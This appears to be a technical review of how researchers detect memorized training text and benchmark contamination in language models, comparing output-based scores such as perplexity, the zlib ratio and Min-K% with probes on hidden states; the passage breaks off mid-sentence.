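# Do Detectors Built on a Language Model's Internal States Find Memorized Text Better Than Output Probabilities?

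## What does a memorization detector have to detect?

Large language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and the models store some of that text closely enough to repeat it. Researchers call this memorization. It matters for copyright, privacy and test scores, because a model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is.

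Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so researchers build detectors to find memorized text. A detector takes a model and a text and returns a score, which should be higher if the model memorized the text. Older detectors use only the model's output. An unusually high probability for a text suggests that the model memorized it. Newer detectors use the model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to its prediction. Papers on the newer detectors often report large gains over the older ones, but tests on more carefully chosen texts have found small gains or none. Part of the disagreement arises because papers use "memorized" to mean different things.

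### From text to next-token probabilities

Almost all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the transformer's computation as a running sum. The model cuts the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the vector at each position. An attention block gathers information from that position and the ones before it, using attention weights that set how much each of them contributes. A feed-forward block then processes each position on its own. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the update in one line:

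$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The hidden state $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. There is one for every position and layer.

After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the hidden state (the LN below) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a raw score for every possible next token. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

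$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

To write text, the model takes a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats the whole computation.

A model's output includes its final distribution and anything computed from it, such as the probability of the actual next token or the perplexity of a whole passage (low when the model predicts the passage well). Hidden states and attention weights are internal, as are predictions made by applying the output layer to an intermediate hidden state, a technique called the logit lens. Only investigators who have the model's weights can run a detector that uses internal states. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, distinguish black-box access, where the investigator can only query the model, from white-box access, which includes the weights and the activation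 of every neuron.

Detectors built on internal states also have far more numbers to work with. The model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. For a text of 100 tokens, that makes about 13 million numbers, compared with 100 probabilities for the tokens that occur in the text. That is too many to set a threshold on by hand, so researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and learns from labeled texts. The last position is a natural place to attach a probe because it is the only one with access to the entire text. Since the model computes its output from the last layer's hidden states, those states contain all the information in the next-token distributions. The question is whether hidden states contain anything more that helps find memorized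 text.

### Three targets under one name

The simplest target is membership, which means whether the text was in the training data. Deciding this from the model, without the data, is called membership inference. The answer depends on what counts as the same text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues note in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) that OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters in its checks on GPT-4, while Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens in its checks on Llama 3.

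*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives the standard definition of extractability. A string is extractable with *k* tokens of context if it directly follows some *k*-token prompt in the training data and the model produces it from that prompt under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Researchers commonly use a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

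Contamination concerns benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes it as test samples, or other information about the test, leaking into training in a way that inflates the score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions derived from a question, as well as word-for-word copies.

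A test question might be absent from the training data in its original English but appear there in a Spanish forum post, with the answer worked out. The question is contaminated, since the model had a chance to learn the answer. It is not a member under an exact-match rule, and it is not extractable, because the standard definition requires the English text to be in the training data. If a detector flags the question, the evaluator will count a hit if the labels mark contamination and a false alarm if they mark membership or extractability.

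Measurements also show that a text can be a member of the training data without being extractable. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) attacked a model of 140 million parameters. They trained 128 reference models on different subsets of the same data to estimate how predictable each text is regardless of membership. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. Yet they could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. Even the easiest one would take about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. A detector could therefore do well on the membership labels here and have nothing to find under the extractability labels.

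*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that extraction always implies membership. That is true by definition if someone has confirmed that the text is in the training data, but a correct completion alone is weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch and collected the 50-token sequences that each model could finish from the first 25 tokens. After they deleted those sequences from the data and trained again, the new models still completed up to 40% of them. Near-duplicates had survived the deletion, so in a looser sense many of these texts were still members. When the researchers deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, about 1% of the completions remained, and these were increasingly patterns that a model can simply continue, such as counting in Roman numerals.

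A model can also reproduce a short continuation it wasn't trained on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages and found that it reproduced 10-token continuations from outside its training data about 24% as often as continuations from inside. They therefore accept a claim of memorization only if the model gives the text a higher probability than comparable texts it wasn't trained on.

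### Labels that come from the output

To evaluate a detector, researchers need texts with known labels. For extractability, they get the labels by giving the model the prompt, decoding greedily and comparing the output with the real continuation. The label is therefore computed from the same next-token probabilities as perplexity.

A high enough output probability guarantees that a training text is extractable. The probability that a model generates a given continuation, when it samples from its full distribution, is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. If this product is above one half, every token's probability is also above one half. Each token is therefore the most probable one at its step, and greedy decoding must reproduce the continuation. For a continuation of 32 tokens, a product above one half is equivalent to a perplexity below $2^{1/32}$, or about 1.022,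 so any training text whose continuation has a perplexity below this threshold is extractable.

Above that threshold, perplexity can rank a text the model fails to recite as more memorized than one it recites. If all 32 tokens have probability 0.4 and every alternative has less, the model recites the text, although the perplexity is 2.5. If 31 tokens have probability 0.99 and one has 0.3 while an alternative has 0.6, the recitation fails, although the perplexity is only about 1.05. Perplexity is therefore close to this label but not identical to it. A score that counted how many of the 32 tokens rank first would match the label perfectly.

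Measurements on real models mostly agree. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) used labels of this kind for Pythia, a family of open models, with 32-token prompts and continuations. They found that sequences with low perplexity were far more likely to count as memorized. But for text that occurs many times in the training data, the sequences the model failed to recite had nearly the same perplexities as the ones it recited, so perplexity was no longer a good predictor.

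"Completes correctly" labels complicate the comparison between outputs and internals. They favor an output-based score, at least if it covers the continuation as well as the prompt, so a probe that beats it has beaten a strong baseline. But the probe also has an advantage, because the final hidden state determines the next-token distribution. A probe trained on these labels can succeed by predicting what the model is about to output, without detecting any trace of the training data. The label is still common in work on model internals. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the same 32-token rule.

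Contamination labels can also come from a model's own output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) counts a test question as leaked only if the model, after answering a different question, goes on to write out the test question in full with its reference answer, and the prompt did not contain that test question. By this rule, 96.3% of the programming benchmark HumanEval leaked into ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The rule gives few false alarms, but it misses every question that a model learned from and cannot recite, which is where a detector would be most useful.

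Membership labels have no such link, because they come from the record of what went into training, not from the model's output. Their weakness is the choice of unseen texts. Evaluators have often used texts published after the model's training data ended, which lets a detector score well by recognizing newer topics. A text-only baseline shows how large this effect is. It is a classifier that sees the same texts but never queries the model, so its score cannot be evidence of memorization. On several published test sets, such classifiers have outscored the reported detectors. A matched split tries to remove the effect by drawing seen and unseen texts so that the text alone does not show which is which. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) built one from 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty. For each pair,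 they flipped a coin to decide which document to train a model on and which to leave out.

### Hits, false alarms and rare positives

A detector scores each text and flags those above a chosen threshold as memorized. The true-positive rate is the share of memorized texts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts it flags. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen memorized text scores higher than a randomly chosen other text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

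Suppose three memorized texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four others score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are twelve ways to pair a memorized text with one of the others, and the memorized text scores higher in nine of them, so the AUC is 0.75. But if no false alarm is acceptable, the threshold must be at least 0.7, and the detector catches only one of the three memorized texts.

Which number matters depends on how common memorized text is, and verbatim copies are rare. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, prompted three open models with the first 50 tokens of training documents. Depending on the model and the corpus, only 0.14% to 0.52% of the generations were at least 50 tokens long and occurred in full in a training document. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy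 Threats of Membership Inference*, use a formula for precision, the share of flagged texts that are truly positive, that takes this rarity into account:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of positives among all texts, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If 500 of 100,000 texts are memorized, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% finds 400 of them but also flags 9,950 texts that aren't memorized, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct. Another detector, or the same one at a different threshold, might have a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 0.1%. It would find only 150 of the memorized texts but wrongly flag only about 100 others, so 60% of its flags would be correct.

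AUC can hide this difference, since most of the area under the curve comes from false-positive rates that nobody would accept in practice. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an image classifier. A simple attack that treats well-predicted images as members was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it caught no members. The paper recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate.

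The coin-flip experiment of Banaei and colleagues shows the same gap for a language model. Their comparison used the best possible reference model, one trained on identical data except for the inserted documents. It reached an AUC of 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, with a single threshold for all subject areas, it caught only 3.8% of the members. If one document in ten had been in the training data, fewer than a third of the flagged documents would be members.

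## What do perplexity, output entropy and the zlib ratio measure, and when do they fail?

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. Output entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and the zlib ratio compares the text's perplexity with how much a file compressor can shrink it. A model may predict a text well because the text was in its training data, or because the text is easy to predict. Most refinements of these scores are meant to distinguish these two cases.

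### Perplexity and entropy

If the model gives each token $x_i$ of an $n$-token text the probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, the perplexity of the text is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A token's loss is $-\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$. It is zero when the model gives the token probability 1, and it grows as the probability falls. The average loss over a text is the log-perplexity, and low values signal memorization. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token probability 1, and a perplexity of 50 means that its average loss was the same as if it had given every token probability 1/50.

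Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5. Their losses, in natural logarithms, are 0.105, 0.223, 0.051 and 0.693. The average loss is 0.268, and its exponential, the perplexity, is about 1.31. The last token contributes almost two thirds of the total loss, so in a short text one hard token can outweigh several easy ones.

The entropy at one position is

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i})\log p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

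where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. To score a whole text, researchers average it over the positions. Low entropy means that the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, as it tends to do when it recites.

If the model gives four candidates at the fourth position the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and zero to the rest of the vocabulary, the entropy there is 1.213. This value doesn't depend on which token actually follows, but the perplexity does. If the most probable candidate follows, its loss is 0.693 and the perplexity of the four-token text is 1.31, as before. If one of the least probable candidates follows, the loss is 2.079 and the perplexity rises to 1.85.

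A model can therefore have low entropy and still predict the wrong word. If someone changes one word of a famous speech, the model may assign nearly all its probability to the original word at that point. Its entropy there is low, as it would be for the real speech, but its loss on the changed word is high.

### Predictable text looks memorized

The main weakness of perplexity as a sign of memorization is that it also depends on how predictable the text is. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) pointed out that any decent model of English will assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. They concluded that a text's perplexity means little unless it is compared with the perplexity of similar texts.

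To make that comparison fair, they planted their own text, which they called a canary. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news, trained a model on it, and computed the log-perplexity of all one billion sentences of that form. (Their version is a total in bits, not an average.) The canary came first, with 14.63. The runner-up, which differed in one digit, had 18.56, so the model considered the canary about 15 times as probable. They turned the canary's rank into a score called exposure:

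$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of possible canaries. A canary ranked first among a billion has an exposure of about 30. Strings of random digits are all equally hard to guess, so only training can explain why one ranks far above the others. Ordinary text has no such list of equally likely alternatives, so investigators must estimate its predictability another way.

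Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each with GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web pages, and checked 100 of the 1,000 with the lowest perplexity. Only 9 contained memorized text. Most of the false alarms were repetitions of a single phrase, such as "I love you".

Perplexity can also miss memorized text. If a memorized passage sits inside a longer stretch of unfamiliar text, the unfamiliar part raises the perplexity of the whole. When the researchers instead ranked samples by their lowest-perplexity 50-token window, the number of memorized samples they found rose from 9 to 33.

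*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) applied perplexity to models that predict DNA sequences one letter at a time, and found that flagging high perplexity worked better than flagging low perplexity. The study took the lowest-perplexity continuation from each of 27 runs. None matched the training data closely enough to count, and 26 were too repetitive or too simple to pass the study's quality checks. The continuations that did match had a higher median perplexity, 1.079 against 1.008.

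### Correcting with zlib or a second model

zlib is a common compression program that shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used it as a cheap measure of how predictable a text is:

$$\text{zlib ratio}(x) = \frac{\log \text{PPL}(x)}{\text{size of } x \text{ in bits after zlib compression}}$$

A low ratio signals memorization because the model predicts the text well even though zlib cannot compress it much. For example, two texts of 240 characters might both have a perplexity of 1.31, and so a log-perplexity of 0.268. One is "I love you." repeated twenty times, which zlib might shrink to 200 bits. The other is a paragraph from a news report, which might need 1,200 bits. Their ratios are about 0.00134 and 0.00022. The zlib ratio therefore makes the news paragraph a much stronger candidate for memorization, although perplexity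 ranks the two texts equally.

The formula divides an average by a total, so a longer text gets a lower ratio even if it is no easier to predict. This did not affect the GPT-2 samples, which all had the same length, but it can distort comparisons between texts of different lengths.

For GPT-2, the zlib ratio raised hits from 9 to 59 per 100. When the researchers started each sample with a few words from the web, perplexity gave 39 hits and the zlib ratio gave 67. But much of what the zlib ratio found was common text, such as headlines and software licenses. Only one hit was a string of random-looking characters. zlib compresses a text using only the repeats within it. A license that appears all over the web has few such repeats, so zlib compresses it about as poorly as a private letter.

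The zlib correction also helps less when the candidates are similar. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) ranked several generated continuations of the same opening. The true continuation did not always have the lowest perplexity, and adding zlib improved the results only marginally, probably because the continuations were about equally repetitive and there was little to correct.

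A reference model is a better judge of predictability because it knows the language and much of the common text on the web. The usual score divides the log-perplexity under the model being tested by the log-perplexity under the reference model:

$$\text{reference ratio}(x) = \frac{\log \text{PPL}_{\text{tested}}(x)}{\log \text{PPL}_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

The reference ratio divides the log of a text's perplexity under the tested model by the log of its perplexity under a reference model, and a low value signals memorization. Suppose an odd text has a perplexity of 90 under the reference model and 60 under the tested model, which saw it in training. A plain text that neither model saw has a perplexity of 5 under both. Perplexity alone ranks the plain text as more memorized. The reference ratio ranks them correctly, with 0.91 for the odd text and 1 for the plain one. In the GPT-2 experiment,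 using the smallest GPT-2 model as a reference gave 41 hits, fewer than zlib, but 13 of its hits across all three ways of generating samples were random-looking strings.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested the correction in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, using texts whose membership they controlled. They generated nonsense passages with LLaMA-2 7B, inserted some into books in the training data of a new 1.3-billion-parameter model, and left others out. For 100-token passages that occurred 1,000 times in a book, perplexity had an AUC of 0.611, while the ratio with LLaMA-2 7B as the reference had an AUC of 0.748. At 100 repetitions, the AUCs were 0.562 and 0.639. Because both groups of passages were generated the same way, differences in topic or style cannot explain these results.

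The passages ranged from very predictable to very strange, and memorization was easier to detect in the strange ones. Among passages repeated 1,000 times, the AUC of the reference ratio rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the strangest. Perplexity alone would tend to rank the strangest passages last.

If the reference model trained on the same text, it may have memorized the text too, and dividing by its log-perplexity then removes part of the memorization signal. Attacks like that of Hayes and colleagues avoid this by using many reference models trained for the purpose, but outsiders seldom have the data to train them.

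### Min-K% and Min-K%++

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no second model. Their hypothesis is that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable. Min-K% therefore ignores the easy tokens and averages the log-probabilities of the hardest $k$ percent:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

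where $S$ is the set of the $k$ percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Values closer to zero signal memorization. In the four-token example, with $k = 50$, the hardest tokens are those with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, and the score is −0.458. The researchers settled on $k = 20$ for real texts.

They tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a benchmark they built from Wikipedia articles about events. The seen texts date from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023. Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for perplexity and 0.65 for the zlib ratio. Using a smaller model trained on the same data as a reference gave 0.66. But the seen and unseen texts in WikiMIA also differ in their subjects, and on the longest passages that Meeus and colleagues planted, which were 100 tokens, Min-K% did slightly worse than perplexity at every number of repetitions.

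Min-K%++, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, adjusts each token for how uncertain the model was at that position:

$$z_i = \frac{\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own distribution. The score is the average of the lowest $k$ percent of the $z_i$, and high values signal memorization. Since $\mu_i = -H_i$, the numerator of $z_i$ is the entropy minus the token's loss. It is positive when the loss is lower than expected under the model's own distribution.

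The paper illustrates this with two tokens that perplexity and Min-K% would treat alike, because both have a probability of 0.2 in a vocabulary of ten. In the first case, the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, so the actual token is the most likely one and the numerator is about +0.65. In the second case, another token has a probability of 0.7 and the remaining eight share 0.1, so the numerator is about −0.60.

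Low entropy by itself suggests memorization, but between two texts with the same loss, the one with higher entropy is the better candidate, because the model predicted it equally well despite being less certain what would come next. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a score on this idea in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*. They subtract a multiple of the entropy from the loss and average the result over the first occurrence of each token. On WikiMIA with GPT-NeoX-20B, subtracting the entropy raised the AUC from 0.685 to 0.723, before they restricted the average to first occurrences.

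Their explanation is that hard texts have both high loss and high entropy, so subtracting entropy removes variation unrelated to training. On WikiMIA, the correction cut the variance of the difference between seen and unseen texts by 53%. If the average difference had stayed the same, the separation, measured in standard deviations, would have improved by 46%. It improved by only 19%, which implies the correction also removed nearly a fifth of the average difference.

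*Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) compares each token with the model's most likely token instead of with the mean, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. It also averages the scores of neighboring tokens. On 64-word WikiMIA texts with Pythia-12B, the new comparison alone lowered the AUC from 0.726 to 0.723, averaging alone raised it to 0.738, and the two together raised it to 0.748.

### Text with many copies

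Prashanth and colleagues found that perplexity stops predicting recitation when a text has many copies in the training data. For each number of duplicates, they used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the perplexities of sequences that Pythia-12B recited with those of sequences it did not. The difference was largest for sequences with six duplicates, so perplexity is most useful when a text has only a few copies.

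The failure on heavily duplicated text is a serious limitation, because sequences with at least six duplicates made up most of the memorized text at every model size. These were largely website boilerplate, software licenses and religious texts. The failure may occur because such texts exist in many near-identical versions. A model trained on hundreds of copies of a license predicts almost every word of every version, and whether it recites one version exactly may depend on a single name or date, which has little effect on an average over all tokens.

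Duplicated text may also be inherently easier to predict. Meeus and colleagues took passages from the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia, and computed their perplexity under two models that were not explicitly trained on the Pile. Passages with more copies had lower perplexity under both. But both models may have been trained on the same passages from elsewhere on the web, so the result does not show how much of the lower perplexity comes from predictability and how much from memorization.

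### Current results on single texts and whole collections

The table gives AUCs from two of the 2026 papers. The WikiMIA and StackMIAsub columns come from Ke and colleagues and are averaged over five models. StackMIAsub contains posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, also split by date. The last column comes from Kwak and Kim, who tested the newer model LLaMA 3.1 8B on an updated WikiMIA.

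| Score | WikiMIA | StackMIAsub | WikiMIA-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.645 | 0.589 | 0.669 |
| Reference model | 0.638 | 0.554 | not tested |
| zlib ratio | 0.661 | 0.558 | 0.673 |
| Min-K% | 0.676 | 0.593 | 0.711 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.677 | 0.587 | 0.827 |
| Loss minus entropy | 0.696 | 0.628 | not tested |
| Gap-K% | not tested | not tested | 0.841 |

No correction helps in every case. The zlib ratio does better than perplexity on Wikipedia but worse on Stack Exchange. Min-K%++ does much better than Min-K% for LLaMA 3.1 but no better on the other two test sets. The AUC of Min-K%++ also falls from 0.827 for LLaMA 3.1 to 0.731 for the version tuned to follow instructions. Methods with similar AUCs can still differ at a low false-positive rate: at 5%, the zlib ratio caught 18.2% of the seen WikiMIA texts and perplexity caught 12.2%. All these figures may partly reflect differences between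 older and newer texts. On MIMIR, a benchmark designed to minimize such differences, perplexity and the zlib ratio both had an average AUC of about 0.545 for Pythia-12B.

Because the signal from a single text is so weak, some researchers score whole collections. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, gave models 100-token prompts from their training data and counted how many edits would turn the 50 generated tokens into the real continuation, with zero edits meaning perfect recitation. They compared this count with the entropy of the real continuation, which measures how varied its tokens are and does not involve the model's output probabilities.

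For single texts, the correlation was about 0.6. Huang and colleagues then pooled all continuations with the same edit count and computed one entropy per pool. For OLMo-2 7B, this raised the correlation to 0.945, while the same procedure with zlib compression gave −0.264. The higher correlation is across about 50 pools, and they accept that their method cannot predict memorization for individual texts. They also found a correlation of 0.965 on LiveBench, a set of test questions newer than the model. The pattern can therefore appear without memorization, and it may largely reflect that less varied text is easier for models to complete.

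They nevertheless used it to decide whether a model had trained on a collection of at least 1,500 texts. They fitted a line to the pools and classified the collection as seen if the predicted entropy at zero edits was above a threshold chosen for each model. This was correct for eight of ten collections. Both errors were false alarms on MIMIR, one for its Wikipedia texts and one for the full benchmark. In both cases the unseen collection scored slightly higher than the seen one, so no threshold could have classified both correctly.

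## What could hidden states reveal that output probabilities do not?

Perplexity, the zlib ratio and Min-K% each reduce a text to a single number, while a probe can use thousands of numbers for every token. The probe's advantage may be smaller than this difference suggests, because a model's full output distributions contain nearly everything in its last layer's hidden states. Hidden states also carry a lot of information about the text that has nothing to do with training.

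### The last hidden state and the full output

The last layer's hidden states hold at least as much information as the output, because the model computes its output from them. The reverse is almost true as well. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, showed how to work back from probabilities to the hidden state. Under the softmax function, the log-ratio of two token probabilities equals the difference between the tokens' raw scores, which is a linear function of the normalized hidden state:

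$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot \text{LN}(h_L)$$

Here $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the rows of the output matrix for tokens $i$ and $j$. If the hidden state has $d$ numbers, $d$ such ratios are usually enough to solve for it, and they require only $d+1$ probabilities. The equations cannot recover the original vector's length, because the normalization step before the output matrix maps every hidden state onto a sphere, which keeps its direction and discards its length (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*).

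The open model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). At each position it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and about 4,097 of these are enough to recover the normalized last hidden state. For a text of 100 tokens, the last layer's states total 409,600 numbers. The full output distributions contain the same information except for the vectors' lengths, but perplexity uses only 100 of the probabilities, one for each token in the text.

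When a probe on last-layer states beats perplexity, the result shows that using many features works better than using one, but not that internal states work better than outputs. A classifier trained on the full output distributions might do equally well. For linear probes, the two approaches are equivalent in principle, because any weighted sum of the numbers in the normalized state is also a weighted sum of log-ratios of output probabilities. An investigator may be able to get these probabilities without the model's weights. Nazir and colleagues describe how to find the log-probability of any chosen token through an API like OpenAI's, which let users raise a token's score until the model selected it.

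Intermediate layers are a better place to look for information that is hard to get from the output probabilities. The model never outputs the hidden states of these layers, and no simple formula recovers them from the final distribution.

### Hidden states also encode the text

A probe that separates seen from unseen texts may be relying on differences in their topic, date or style. It was long unclear how much of the text a hidden state contains, because several steps in a transformer individually discard information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the model as a whole almost surely discards none. Different texts produce different hidden states at the last position, so the vector at that position is enough to identify the entire text.

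The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof constructs one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initialization therefore has zero probability of picking weights that give both texts the same state, and the proof shows that gradient descent does not move the weights into that set. It assumes smooth activation functions, step sizes below 1 and exact real numbers.

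Real models round their numbers, so the researchers also looked directly for collisions, where two prompts produce nearly identical states. They compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. Their algorithm can also reconstruct a text from the hidden states at every position of one layer. It works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error. Recovering a text from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they left an efficient method to future work.

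*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from the last hidden state to the next-token distribution. For a fixed model, the text and the final distribution therefore determine each other. Running the text through the model again reproduces every intermediate state, so hidden states contain no information that can't be recovered from the full outputs. Any advantage they give a detector must come from making that information easier to use.

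Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, the information is still present in the hidden states. This holds for properties of the text, such as its language or topic. Membership also depends on the model, since the same paragraph can be in one model's training data and absent from another's. A membership probe may therefore fail because training on the text left no trace in the hidden states.

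### What a random split guarantees

When researchers randomly choose which texts a model trains on, a probe can't succeed by recognizing newer topics, because no property of a text predicts whether it was chosen.

Suppose they first apply a probe to a model that trained on none of the texts. Its hidden states depend only on the text and the weights, and both are unrelated to the coin flips, so the probe's expected AUC is 0.5 on texts held out from its own training. They then train another probe on a model that trained on the selected half. If this probe does better than chance on held-out texts, the information must have come through the weights, because only the weights were affected by the coin flips for those texts. A text-only classifier could not do the same unless it contained the model's weights.

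This argument depends on testing the probe on held-out texts, because a hidden state identifies its text and a flexible probe could score perfectly on its training texts by storing their labels. In a paired design like that of Banaei and colleagues, both documents in a pair must also go on the same side of the probe's train-test split. Otherwise the probe could use a test document's resemblance to a training document with the opposite label.

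Chance can also produce a small apparent gain. With 500 seen and 500 unseen test texts, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so a result of 0.53 would not be surprising.

Even a clear success under these conditions does not show whether the output probabilities contain the same signal. Training on a text usually lowers its loss, which is computed from those probabilities, and a probe may be detecting only the lower loss.

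### Is the loss enough?

Under one assumption about training, the loss is enough, provided the investigator also knows how hard the text is. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved this result, which they tested on image classifiers. They assumed that training amounts to drawing weights $\theta$ at random, with a probability that depends only on the total loss over the training set $D$:

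$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{z \in D}\text{loss}_\theta(z)\right)$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the training is. At low temperatures, nearly all the probability goes to weights with a very low total loss.

Now take a text $x$ and hold the other training texts fixed. If $x$ had an even chance of inclusion, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is a member as the probability of these weights when training includes $x$, divided by their probability when it does not. The two probabilities differ in only two ways. Including $x$ adds the factor $\exp(-\text{loss}_\theta(x)/T)$, and it changes the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Everything about the other texts cancels, which leaves

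$$\log(\text{odds of membership}) = \frac{\tau(x) - \text{loss}_\theta(x)}{T}$$

$$\tau(x) = -T\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{\text{loss}_{\theta'}(x)}{T}\right)\right]$$

The average in the second line is over models $\theta'$ trained without $x$. The calibration term $\tau(x)$ is therefore a kind of typical loss on $x$ among these models, with extra weight on those that predict $x$ well.

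With $T = 1$, a text with a loss of 2 and a calibration term $\tau$ of 3 has log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance of being a member. An easier text with the same loss but a $\tau$ of 2 has a 50% chance, so its low loss is not evidence of membership. A perplexity threshold assumes the same $\tau$ for every text. Reference models are an attempt to estimate $\tau$ for each text.

The formula uses the tested model's weights only to compute the loss. Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that white-box access does not help an investigator who can estimate $\tau$ well enough.

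Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, rejected the assumption that the probability of training ending at particular weights depends only on the total loss. That assumption suits a training method that adds carefully chosen random noise and shrinks its steps toward zero. But developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent, which takes a finite number of steps that remain fairly large. The probability then also depends on the loss's gradient, which gives its slope with respect to each weight, and on its Hessian matrix $H$, which describes how those slopes change.

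Their version of the optimal score adds several terms to the loss. Leaving out factors very close to 1, the two that matter most are

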